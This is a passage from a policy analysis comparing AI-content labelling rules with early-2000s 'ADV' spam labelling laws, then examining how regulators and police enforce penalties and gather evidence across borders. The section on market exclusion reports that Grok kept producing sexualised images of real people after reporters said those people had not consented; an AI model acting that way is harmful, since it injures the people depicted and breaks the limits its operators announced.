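Governments faced a similar problem with spam two decades ago, since recipients could rarely tell who had sent a message or from where. Several governments required senders of unsolicited commercial email to begin the subject line with a fixed code, usually "ADV:", so that people could recognise advertisements and software could sort or delete them. Most senders ignored the rule, and spam kept growing. But the American laws were tested only briefly, and the email label lacked one feature that AI marks can have.

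### Twenty state laws and one successful case

The fullest account is *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. It lists 20 states that passed labelling laws: Colorado in 2000, four states in 2002, fourteen in 2003 and Illinois in 2004. Most of these laws covered unsolicited advertising in general, but some covered only sexually explicit messages, which needed a code such as "ADV:ADLT". The federal CAN-SPAM Act overrode all of them when it took effect on 1 January 2004, so most had lasted less than a year.

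Few surviving records show what the legislatures hoped for. Arizona's legislature expected the label to make investigations easier, because anyone can check a subject line for a missing code. In California, a state Assembly committee noted that critics doubted the state could enforce the rule against spam from outside the state.

Those doubts were justified. FTC staff contacted the attorney general's office in each of the 20 states and found one successful case, in California, where a court imposed a $2 million civil penalty. The complaint in that case alleged breaches of almost every provision of the state's spam law, not just the labelling rule. Missouri filed two cases but could not serve court papers on the defendants. Several other offices said the federal Act had overridden their laws before they could sue anyone. State officials told the FTC that the main obstacle was identifying and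 locating the senders.

Compliance also looked very low. In a sample that FTC staff examined in April 2003, 2 per cent of messages had "ADV" in the subject line. *Spam*, a briefing for Congress (Figliola, 2006), gives the sample size as 1,000 messages.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The FTC counted only five states with labelling laws in force at the time (Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, South Dakota and Utah), and about one American in twenty lived in them. If every sender had labelled the messages going to those states and no others, roughly 5 per cent of a national sample would have carried the code. The share under full compliance was probably higher, because the FTC's list leaves out California, although its own footnotes cite a Californian labelling bill from 1998 and date the $2 million case to 2002. Adding California raises that share to about 17 per cent. Compliance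 was poor either way, but most of the unlabelled messages may have broken no labelling law. Senders also could not tell from an email address which state the recipient lived in, which was one of the reasons Congress gave for replacing the state laws.

### Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea and Japan tried national labels. A 2001 Korean law required "ADV", in Korean characters, in the subject line of unsolicited advertisements. Many senders disguised the label with irregular characters, as in "A*D*V*", which a person can read but a simple filter will miss. In 2002 the legislature outlawed such alterations. Spam still did not decline, so in December the legislature also required an "@" sign in the subject line, raised the fines and added criminal penalties.

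The FTC knew of no study that tested whether the "@" sign helped. According to Figliola, an April 2005 ranking by the security company Sophos put South Korea second as a source of spam, with 25 per cent, behind the United States with 36 per cent. That gives little reason to think the sign helped, but botnets make such rankings a poor guide to where spammers live.

Japan's law of April 2002 required five Japanese characters and a star, which together meant "unsolicited email advertisement". Government data from 2004 suggested that spam had not decreased since. The figures from both countries are weak evidence that the labels failed, because spam was growing in most places at the time and might have grown faster without them. The FTC also cited no count of how many Korean or Japanese advertisements carried the labels.

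The British evidence is more telling because the authorities could have reached the senders. The UK required unsolicited advertisements to be identifiable as soon as they arrived, and a prefix such as "ADV:" would have been enough. A parliamentary group reported in 2003 that most unsolicited email sent within the country broke this rule, including email from organisations that otherwise considered themselves law-abiding. They presumably expected no one to enforce it.

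### Why the FTC advised against a national label

CAN-SPAM requires senders to identify commercial email clearly as advertising but, as Figliola notes, does not specify how or where. Congress told the FTC to produce either a plan for a subject-line label or its reasons for opposing one, rather than requiring senders to use "ADV".

The FTC interviewed 30 people from 19 organisations in early 2005, including consumer groups, marketers and engineers. It also used its legal powers to demand data from nine internet providers that together held more than 60 per cent of American consumer email accounts. Of the 104 public comments it received, 47 came from industry groups, and 40 of those opposed any label. More than half of the 57 from individuals generally favoured one. In June 2005 the FTC voted 4–1 to send Congress a report opposing compulsory labels.

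Its central argument was that if providers or customers filtered on the label, they would lose honest companies' mail and still receive the fraudulent mail. Honest companies would include the label, but fraudulent senders, who were already breaking other laws, would leave it out. A representative of AOL, then one of the largest providers, told the FTC that the label would not help AOL remove the spam that most customers complained about.

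The label would not help investigators either. Spam typically broke several rules already, so a violation was easy to prove. In an earlier report based on more than 60 spam cases, the FTC had listed three harder problems: identifying and locating the spammer, proving that person's legal responsibility, and collecting the money. A missing label does not help with any of these. The FTC preferred sender authentication, a technical check that a message really comes from the domain it names, which a later section covers.

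The label was also an inefficient way for providers to block spam. A mail server has to accept nearly the whole message before it can read the subject line, so the provider has already used the bandwidth to receive it. Providers also had better signals. They blocked mail from internet addresses known for spam and trained filters on their customers' complaints. Microsoft said in 2004 that its filter stopped 95 per cent of the spam arriving at Hotmail, its free email service.

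The FTC's warning that filtering would punish honest advertisers fits poorly with its own finding that many providers ignored the state labels while they were in force. Of the companies it interviewed, only United Online definitely used "ADV" in its filter, and only as one of several factors. Filtering therefore cannot explain why FTC staff found so few labelled messages.

### The case for the label

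Consumer Action and the Consumer Federation of America accepted that a label would not stop fraudsters, but they wanted people to be able to set aside ordinary advertising. The Federation saw the label as second best after Congress declined to require consent in advance. Consumer Action added that a label would help people recognise companies that followed the rules, so they could open those companies' messages, or unsubscribe from them, with less fear of attracting more spam. Pew Research Center's *Canning Porn Spam* (2005) reported that 32 per cent of email users identified spam by looking at the subject line.

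Jon Leibowitz, the commissioner who voted against the report, argued that Congress had wanted the label as a convenience for consumers, but the FTC had judged it as a tool against fraud. He pointed out that the opposition in Congress had come from legitimate marketers, who feared that people would not read mail marked "ADV". Honest advertising also made up a growing share of the email that reached people as filters removed more of the fraud. He cited a survey in which 82 per cent of respondents called unsolicited bulk email unwelcome even when it came from legitimate businesses. Since few providers had filtered on the label, he saw no reason to think they would start.

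Leibowitz conceded that the label would do little to curb fraudulent spam or help enforcement. Another commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, agreed with him about the label's usefulness but voted with the majority because consumers already had filters that could do the same job.

Some supporters also saw the label as an extra charge to bring once the authorities had caught a sender. The FTC replied that it would matter only against senders who were generally law-abiding and easy to find. This is a fair answer for fraudulent spam, since prosecutors could already bring charges over falsified sender details and a missing opt-out. It is less convincing when the missing label is the only clear violation.

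### The label that did become law

CAN-SPAM did require one label. It required the FTC to prescribe a warning for sexually explicit commercial email. From May 2004, senders had to put "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" in the subject line of such messages and keep explicit images out of the part recipients saw on opening them. Violators faced civil suits, fines of up to $250,000 and possible imprisonment, according to the FTC.

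This label was federal, had fixed wording and came with enforcement, so it was a better test than "ADV". Compliance was higher, though still low. The FTC had no reliable national figure, but its *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (December 2005) cites one large provider that examined two months of sexually explicit email before filtering and found the label on 25 per cent of it. Techdirt's *Washed Up Or Not, Porn Spammers Are Ignoring New Rules* described a study in which many senders used the phrase or a misspelling of it, much as Korean senders had written "A*D*V*", but broke most of the Act's other rules.

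The rule did give the authorities grounds to charge companies. In July 2005 the FTC announced cases against seven businesses that paid others to send explicit email. Four of them settled for a total of $1.159 million and agreed to monitor the people they paid. In an earlier case the defendants worked from the United States through a company registered in Cyprus, and the Cypriot government helped the FTC connect them to it. In all of these cases the FTC pursued the business that profited from the messages, because that business was often easier to find than the sender.

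Explicit email became a smaller part of spam. At one large provider it fell from 23 per cent of all incoming email in early 2004, before the rule, to 6 per cent a year later. The FTC thought that law enforcement and better filters had probably both contributed, but did not attribute the fall to either. Techdirt reported that the number of explicit messages had increased after the rule, and that their share fell only because other spam was growing faster. The figures therefore cannot show that the label reduced explicit email.

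### Who obeyed the rest of the Act

CAN-SPAM's other rules applied to all commercial email. Senders had to use honest sender details and subject lines, give a postal address, and let recipients opt out of further messages. Compliance varied widely depending on the companies examined.

FTC staff tested 100 leading online retailers in 2005. All of them offered an opt-out, and 89 per cent honoured it. ClickZ's *E-Marketers Not Fully CAN-SPAM Compliant* reports a Jupiter Research study of more than fifty leading marketers. The study found that about a third of their offers broke the Act and that nearly a quarter of the marketers kept sending email after a customer had opted out. Well-known companies with reputations to protect mostly complied, but a substantial minority were careless about it.

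Compliance among spammers was far lower. Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005) reported that the email security company MX Logic checked a random sample of 10,000 spam messages every week in 2004 and found that 97 per cent broke the Act. Monthly compliance ranged from 0.54 per cent in July to 7 per cent in December. It never rose above that level, and in 2006 it stayed below 1 per cent, according to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*.

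Neither set of numbers describes commercial email as a whole, because a list of leading retailers leaves out the offenders and a sample of spam leaves out most of the mail that people were happy to receive. One of the computer scientists the FTC hired to assess the law explained the difference in the numbers in *Spam and the CAN-SPAM Act*, saying that companies that can be identified will probably comply and those that cannot may not.

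### Did the Act reduce spam?

People at the time disagreed about whether spam was rising or falling. At a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, John McCain, said spam made up 64 to 83 per cent of all email, up from 45 per cent a year earlier. In late 2005 the FTC reported that the volume of spam had begun to level off and that less was reaching inboxes. AOL claimed a 75 per cent drop in the spam its members received in 2004, but filters can cause such a drop even if spammers send as much as before.

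*CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2009) tested whether the Act affected senders, based on 2.07 million messages that spammers had sent to bait addresses between 1998 and 2008. Kigerl used an interrupted time series, which models the trend up to a given date and then tests whether it shifts afterwards. The volume of spam did not change significantly when the Act took effect, nor did the share of messages with an opt-out or a postal address. The share with an accurate subject line fell by about nine percentage points from an average of 81 per cent, but the decline had begun in 2002, before the Act.

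Kigerl acknowledges the study's limits. The internet was growing quickly, which could have hidden a modest effect. The software counted a subject line as accurate if any significant word in it also appeared in the message, and its results agreed only weakly with a human reader's. Kigerl also searched for words such as "advertisement" or "adv" to measure whether messages were identified as advertisements. Here the software agreed with the reader no better than chance, so Kigerl dropped the measure. CAN-SPAM had set no wording for this notice, which makes it hard for any program to find. The adult label had a fixed phrase, so software could find it unless senders misspelled it.

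A later study, *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015), compared 5.5 million messages with monthly news reports of enforcement up to 2013. Months with more trials and convictions were followed by less spam. Fines made no detectable difference, perhaps because spammers earned enough to pay them. Spam was lower when spammers spent more days in detention overall, but higher when the news reported more detentions. Kigerl suggests that brief detentions made the punishment look trivial, which is plausible but untested. All of these findings are correlations, so something else that changed in the months with more trials may explain the drop in spam.

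If the result on fines holds for AI content, it is discouraging, because the labelling rules in the EU, South Korea and California also rely mainly on financial penalties. Regulators would have to find a fraud group like B before they could fine it, and the group could then ignore the fine.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The rule on visible labels closely resembles the "ADV" requirement. Deployers have to add the label themselves, just as advertisers had to type a code, and B will leave it out for the same reason that spammers did. An unlabelled deepfake may also do more harm than an unlabelled advertisement, because people can usually tell that an email selling diet pills is an advertisement but may never realise that a celebrity's endorsement is fake.

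"ADV" laws put the duty to label on the sender alone, so a spammer could break them by doing nothing. When a provider such as A puts a machine-readable mark on everything its system produces, a user who doesn't want the mark has to remove it. An operation as careless as CopyCop, which left its model's remarks in published articles, might not bother to do so.

Platforms could also learn more from marks on AI content than email providers learned from "ADV". By 2005 providers could recognise most spam from its origin and from customers' complaints, so the label added little. Software that tries to recognise AI content without a mark is much less dependable, as the Institute for the Study of War found with its suspect Russian videos.

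Like the marketers who lobbied against "ADV", AI providers have a reason to resist marking their content, since a mark can put off customers, as OpenAI reportedly feared. But a regulator has to persuade only a limited number of companies, most of which have offices and revenue to protect, whereas "ADV" depended on every sender complying.

This advantage disappears with open-weight models, because their operators can leave out the mark as easily as spammers left out "ADV". A rule that binds the operator then has the same weakness as Missouri's labelling law, which applied to its two defendants but gave the state no way to bring them to court.

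## What happens when a regulator penalises a company with no local presence?

A regulator that can find the company behind a breach can investigate and fine it, but a company with no office, staff or money in the regulator's country can often ignore the fine. Two American companies have done so: Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, and the message board 4chan. The regulator can then exclude the company from its market, but that threat matters only if the company wants customers there.

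### Elephants and mice

In the 1990s Peter Swire, an American law professor, divided those who break internet rules into elephants and mice, a distinction he returned to in *Elephants and Mice Revisited* (2005). Elephants are large organisations with offices, assets and reputations. The law works fairly well against them because they cannot hide from a regulator, though they may be strong enough to fight one. It works badly against mice, which are small and mobile and can reopen elsewhere under another name when the authorities shut them down.

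Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that governments can still control much of what people do online. Movius (2007), reviewing the book, summarises its main claim as being that governments do this by coercing local intermediaries. *Against Cyberanarchy*, an article Goldsmith wrote in the 1990s, had already made part of the argument. Most internet users have no presence or assets in the states that want to regulate them, so the rules mainly affect local users and internet providers. They affect people abroad indirectly, when those people depend on a company with a local presence.

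In the book's best-known example, a Paris court in 2000 ordered Yahoo, an American company, to stop French users from reaching its auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo at first said it would not comply, but it had a French subsidiary and money at stake in France, and within months it banned such items from its auction site. Kerr (2007), in *Enforcing Law Online*, found the book's argument persuasive but thought its reliance on anecdotes left out much of the detail.

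Producer A is an elephant and B is a mouse. C behaves like a mouse, although the government behind it has plenty of assets. Clearview and 4chan fit neither description well. Both are easy to identify and have hired lawyers to argue their cases, but they have no assets in Europe to seize.

### From the decision to the money

A regulator normally has to notify a company of the accusation and let it reply before fining it. The company can appeal against the decision in the courts of the regulator's jurisdiction. If it neither appeals nor pays, the regulator has to turn the fine into a debt that a court will enforce.

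How a regulator can collect a penalty depends on where the company's assets are, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee from Ofcom, the British communications regulator (Griffiths, 2026). If the company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can obtain a court judgment and send bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom often needs foreign police and private specialists to find assets and people to serve with papers. Some services have deliberately registered in places where the company register contains little information. Even after finding assets abroad, Ofcom needs a foreign court to recognise the British judgment.

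Courts often enforce foreign judgments over private debts. A German supplier that wins a case against an American customer can usually get an American court to enforce the judgment. But courts in many countries won't collect foreign fines, following the principle Chief Justice John Marshall stated in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Collecting a fine is an act of enforcement, and a country's power to enforce its laws normally stops at its border. Judges would also have to decide which foreign policies deserved their help, a choice that governments prefer to make by treaty. EU countries, for example, have agreed to collect some of one another's fines.

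In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court asked whether a foreign law was meant to punish an offence against the public or to compensate a private person. A fine for a missing AI label punishes an offence against the public. Most American states have also adopted a uniform law on enforcing foreign money judgments that expressly excludes fines.

American courts have a second ground for refusal when a judgment concerns speech. In 1995 a federal court in Washington refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The SPEECH Act of 2010 made this protection uniform for defamation. An American court may now enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost under American law. The foreign court's claim to jurisdiction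 must also meet American standards. Defendants can ask for a declaration that the judgment is unenforceable before the winner tries to collect.

The Act does not cover a labelling fine, because the fine has nothing to do with defamation. A company could still argue that a compulsory label violates the First Amendment, but the argument might not succeed, because American law lets governments require businesses to disclose plain facts in their advertising. The company would probably not need this argument, since the rule against enforcing foreign penalties would be enough to block the fine.

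### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview copies photographs of faces from the public web and sells a search tool based on them, mainly to police forces. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. The French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not obeyed its order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million, and there is no sign that Clearview has paid any of them.

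The Dutch authority also warned organisations in the Netherlands that it could fine them for using Clearview. This method, which Goldsmith and Wu describe, can keep the tool out of Dutch police stations without Clearview's cooperation, but it doesn't help the Dutch people whose faces are already in the database.

In Britain, Clearview contested the penalty. By the regulator's account in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the ICO, the British data protection authority, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it considered Clearview's work for foreign law enforcement and security agencies outside British data protection law. The ICO appealed to the Upper Tribunal and won on three of its four grounds in October 2025, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). But the Upper Tribunal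 settled only whether the regulator had jurisdiction. It returned to the lower tribunal the question of whether the fine should stand, according to *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law* by the law firm RPC (2026). In December 2025, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal.

More than three years after the fine, the parties were still arguing about whether the ICO could impose it. Even if the ICO wins, it will have to collect the money from an American company.

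### Ofcom and 4chan

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services that British users can reach, wherever the company is based. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act Enforcement* (Curcio, 2026) lists the penalties Ofcom imposed on 4chan. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the site £20,000 for not answering requests for information, and daily penalties added £6,000. In March 2026 it fined the site another £520,000, including £450,000 for having no age checks on pornography. 4chan has not paid. When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000, the site's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as Scottish Legal News reported in *And finally… spin your wheels*.

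4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, asking the court to stop it from applying the Act to them. Ofcom replied that it was part of the British state and therefore immune. Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed and dismissed the case on 15 September 2026, writing that the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether the fines violated the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect them.

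*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge on what would happen if Ofcom tried to enforce a penalty in the United States. He says that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and do not have to enforce foreign penal judgments at all. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the judge's remarks do not bind any later court, but they follow the long-standing rule against enforcing foreign penalties.

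Ofcom's wider record is similar. By 6 October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, according to Griffiths. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. Two weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a House of Commons committee that if foreign courts stood in the way, there would come a point where "we won't be able to recover that money".

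A fine is meant to change behaviour as well as collect money. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes a report of the same hearing by the political blog Guido Fawkes, according to which four of the nine that had not paid had blocked visitors from the UK and three were still running unchanged. A site that blocks British visitors has stopped most of the harm the Act is meant to prevent in Britain, even if it never pays. Byrne adds that Ofcom sent demands to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused. If so, many others may have complied, although platforms that did not refuse did not necessarily comply, and Byrne campaigns against the Act.

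| Regulator and company | Penalty | Paid? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands against Clearview | €95.7 million in total | No sign of payment | Fines imposed in 2022–2024 |
| ICO against Clearview | £7.5 million | No | Jurisdiction upheld; appeal permitted in December 2025 |
| Ofcom against 4chan | £546,000 in total | No | American case dismissed in September 2026; collection untested |
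| Ofcom against all 11 providers | Over £7 million | £135,000 | Recovery work under way in October 2026 |

These cases are weak evidence about producer A. Ofcom has mostly pursued small, high-risk services so far, nearly all of them overseas. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay, partly because they are more likely to have British assets.

### Local representatives

One way to reach a company abroad is to make it appoint a *local representative*, a person or firm in the regulator's territory authorised to deal with the authorities on its behalf. The regulator can then send notices to a local address, and some laws also let it penalise the representative. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms and other online intermediaries, makes a foreign company's representative liable for breaches of the Act.

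The AI Act requires a representative in only two situations. Article 22 applies to providers outside the EU that offer high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants. Article 54 applies to foreign developers of general-purpose models, with an exception for many open-source ones. A provider bound only by Article 50 needs no representative, so a foreign company that builds an image app on someone else's model may have nobody in Europe to receive a notice. Producer A will usually have a representative because of its models, but an Article 54 representative handles the rules on models, not Article 50.

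South Korea's AI Basic Act requires large AI businesses without an address in Korea to appoint a domestic agent. The rule applies to businesses with annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about 700 million dollars), 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. If the agent breaches its duties, the law treats the breach as the company's own. But those duties concern safety reports and high-impact AI, not labels. The maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

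A representative helps only if the company appoints one. Data protection law already required Clearview to have a representative in the EU, and the Italian authority ordered the company to appoint one when it imposed the fine. B would never appoint one, because that would give the police a name.

### Exclusion from the market

If a company will not pay a penalty, the regulator can still try to have its service blocked in the country. In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and children, many of which appeared on the social network X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within a week.

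X had already restricted image generation on its site to paying users. On 14 January it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks later that month, Malaysia on 23 January. Indonesia restored access on 1 February on condition that the company kept its commitments.

The blocks evidently got xAI's attention, but British, European and Californian authorities were also putting pressure on the company, so it is hard to tell how much difference the blocks made. They were also easy to get around with a VPN, and Malaysians could still get answers from Grok's account on X. Reporters who tested the chatbot in early February still obtained sexualised images of people, despite telling it that those people had not consented.

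Italy had an earlier success with ChatGPT. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI, which then had no office in the EU, to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. Both companies wanted to keep their users, so they had a reason to negotiate.

It may be hard for regulators to block a website over a missing label. EU product rules, which also apply to AI systems, let national authorities restrict or withdraw a product that breaks the law, but they allow website blocking only as a last resort to remove a serious risk. A generator that leaves watermarks off holiday pictures is unlikely to pose such a risk, though one used mainly for fraud might.

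Under British law, Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's UK income or block the site, but only while the site is still breaking the rules. Griffiths told the Lords committee that Ofcom cannot use this power just because a company has not paid a fine, and suggested changing the law. Byrne says that 4chan has already accepted the possibility of a block.

Exclusion has even less effect on B and C, because neither offers Europeans a service that an authority could block. Their content reaches Europeans through social networks and advertising systems that also serve many other purposes.

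### Resistance from the company's own government

A regulator may also face opposition from the company's home government. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules aimed at American technology companies. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who, in its view, censored Americans. That December, less than three weeks after the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Act.

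Either of two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act or the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further by removing the immunity on which Judge Contreras relied, so that Americans could sue a foreign regulator over its orders. A regulator that fined an American company for missing labels might then have to defend itself in an American court, and could lose money there. Byrne, who supports the GRANITE Act, wrote in October 2026 that it was before both the House and the Senate.

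This pressure could protect A even though A usually has assets in Europe. A European authority that can easily collect a fine from a large American company may still hesitate to impose one if the result could be tariffs on European exports. So far the EU has kept both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and the fine on X shows that the threats did not stop enforcement altogether. It is harder to know whether they deterred regulators from bringing other cases.

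### Who can impose an Article 50 penalty?

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a penalty under Article 50 against anyone, in Europe or abroad. This is unsurprising, since the duties had applied for only four months.

Many member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for choosing the authorities that would issue such penalties. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that as of 17 June 2026 nine countries had named both kinds of authority the Act requires, one to supervise AI systems on the market and the other to oversee the bodies that certify them. Twelve countries, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, had partly done so, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had named neither. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* warns that the Commission can take legal action against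 countries that miss the deadline.

Even the Institute's count of nine is uncertain. It includes Denmark because of a law in force since August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), published four days after Article 50 took effect, reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. Perhaps the 2025 law did not give Danish authorities power over all of the Act's rules.

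The delays matter most for B and C, because national authorities handle their cases. In a country that has not appointed an authority, there may be nobody who can fine even a local advertising agency for an unlabelled deepfake. The AI Office, which will usually supervise A, does not depend on these appointments.

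## Can police and courts reach a producer abroad?

Police and courts will often help their foreign counterparts in ways they will not help a foreign regulator. They can search an office, hand over bank records or send a suspect abroad for trial. But they do this mainly in criminal cases, and under most labelling laws a missing label is only an administrative breach. Criminal cooperation is therefore available against producer B, whose adverts are also fraud, but rarely against a producer whose only breach is a missing label.

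### How a request travels

Suppose a pensioner in Brazil loses her savings to an advert like B's. It ran on an American social network, and the police want the private messages of whoever bought it. A Brazilian prosecutor drafts a request for mutual legal assistance and passes it to Brazil's central authority, the office that handles such requests. That office sends it to the US Justice Department, which checks it and forwards it to the federal prosecutor in the district where the company keeps the records. The federal prosecutor reviews it again, while also handling the office's own cases, and asks a judge to order disclosure. For such an order, American law typically requires probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime. The company then sends the messages to the Justice Department, which sends them to Brazil.

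The President's Review Group, an expert panel that examined American surveillance in 2013, estimated that requests took about ten months on average to go through the American part of this route, and some took much longer. It blamed the duplicate reviews and the Justice Department's international office, whose funding had stayed flat or fallen while requests for electronic records multiplied. Stanford CIS (2015), a law school research centre, noted that few countries had given their central authorities more resources.

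Newer averages are scarce. The European Commission also gave an average of ten months when it proposed a faster system in 2018, though it may have been repeating the American estimate.

Delay seems to be a bigger problem than outright refusal. The Home Office's *Communication data requests to the US Department of Justice* (2013) provisionally counts 232 British requests for telephone or internet data, none of them formally refused. It does not show how many requests produced the data, or how quickly.

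Police often need to make more than one request. If they learn from the messages that the buyer used a server in Singapore and logged in from Cambodia, they need help from two more countries. At ten months each, three requests in a row would take two and a half years. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, partly solves this by letting police ask another member to preserve data for at least 60 days while they prepare the formal request. This protects the evidence, but B can keep advertising in the meantime.

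### Why a missing label does not qualify

*Provisions of the draft UN treaty* (2024), from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, compares the Budapest Convention with the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime article by article. Under both treaties, countries help each other with criminal investigations and with collecting electronic evidence of crimes. A regulator investigating a breach of Article 50 of the AI Act has no crime to name in its request, so the request fails before anyone considers the other country's law.

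The European Investigation Order, which most EU states use to gather evidence from one another, is a partial exception. An administrative authority can sometimes use it to request evidence if the accused could appeal to a criminal court. This may help a German authority obtain evidence in Spain, but the order doesn't apply outside the EU.

A state that made missing labels a crime could still be refused help under *dual criminality*, the condition that an act must be a crime in both states. The UN treaty lets a state refuse assistance on this ground or help anyway. A state may also refuse trivial matters, which could easily include an unlabelled video that harmed nobody. The rule is stricter for extradition. The act must normally be punishable in both states, although a state may make an exception if its own law allows it.

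Under the Budapest Convention, dual criminality depends on whether the suspect's conduct is a crime in both countries, even if they name the offence differently. A country with no law on deepfakes can therefore still help pursue a producer who uses them to defraud people, because fraud is a crime there. The rule does not help enforce labelling rules, since few countries punish someone merely for publishing a realistic video without a label.

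The forgery offence in both treaties may fill only part of this gap. It covers altering or inputting data to produce "inauthentic data", which could include a deepfake, but the forger must intend people to treat the data as authentic "for legal purposes". A cloned voice that instructs a bank to transfer money might qualify, but a deepfake of a celebrity promoting an investment probably would not.

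Cooperation is much easier when the content is itself criminal in both countries. The UN treaty requires its members to outlaw computer-related fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent, among other things. Extortion is a crime almost everywhere. The label hardly matters in these cases, because a deepfake of child abuse is illegal even if clearly labelled.

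### Countries that punish unlabelled deepfakes

A few places do impose criminal penalties. Since 2024 the French penal code has made it an offence to publish AI-generated images or speech of a person without that person's consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or expressly described as such. The maximum penalty is two years in prison if the content appears online. The offence covers B's celebrity advert but not an advert with an invented doctor, because the doctor is not a real person.

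Italy's 2025 AI law makes it a crime to cause someone unjust harm by spreading, without their consent, AI-altered images or voices that could pass for genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. A clear label would probably take a video outside the offence, so in practice the law punishes some people for spreading unlabelled deepfakes. The harm requirement makes it narrower than the French law.

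South Korea's election law bans deepfake campaign videos in the 90 days before a vote, and violators face up to seven years in prison. Before that period, such videos need a label, and omitting it carries only an administrative fine.

Florida requires a disclaimer on certain political adverts made with generative AI, and omitting it can be a misdemeanour. But the criminal penalty applies only to the person the advert already names as paying for or approving it, so it doesn't cover an operation like C that uses false identities.

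These laws give prosecutors grounds to request help from another country, but that country may have no equivalent law. France and Italy might well help each other over a deepfake that harmed someone. Neither could count on similar help from Cambodia, unless the deepfake was also part of a fraud.

### Asking the company directly

Governments have tried to avoid the ten-month wait by letting investigators send orders straight to the company that holds the data. All of these routes are for criminal cases, and some cover only serious crimes.

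The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2022, is designed to let police ask a foreign service provider directly for subscriber information, such as a customer's name, address and payment details. Police could also request a domain name's registration details, which could help identify the owner of the website behind B's advert. They could use the Protocol in any criminal investigation, including a French one into an unlabelled deepfake. The Protocol needed five ratifications to take effect, and by the end of 2023 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it.

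The American CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms that American companies must obey US warrants even for data they store abroad. It also allows agreements under which approved foreign governments can order data directly from American companies. Britain and Australia were the first to sign such agreements. Orders under both must concern crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which usually includes fraud but excludes a failure to label AI content. The Act also forbids foreign governments to use these orders to infringe freedom of speech, which could matter if one of them tried to find out who made an unlabelled political video.

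The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026) explain in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* that the regulation covers criminal proceedings, and that an accompanying directive requires companies offering services in the EU to designate an establishment or representative there to receive orders. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, a company has ten days to respond to an order, or eight hours in an emergency.

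Prosecutors can order subscriber data for any crime. For the content of messages, the crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for offences such as attacks on information systems. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* notes that the authorities in the company's host state may also have to receive a copy of a content order, and can object on grounds that include the act not being a crime there. Fraud is among the offences exempt from that objection if the penalty is high enough.

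The French deepfake offence therefore gives prosecutors one fast way to act on a missing label, which is to order a social network's European representative to identify the account that posted the video. They could not use the Regulation to read that account's messages, because the offence's two-year maximum sentence is too low. Italian prosecutors could, because Italy's offence carries up to five years, but American law generally bars US companies from giving message content directly to a foreign government without a CLOUD Act agreement.

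The EU's e-Evidence system is not yet complete. ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026) reported that in March the Commission opened proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported fully adopting the accompanying directive. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries on the day the Regulation took effect.

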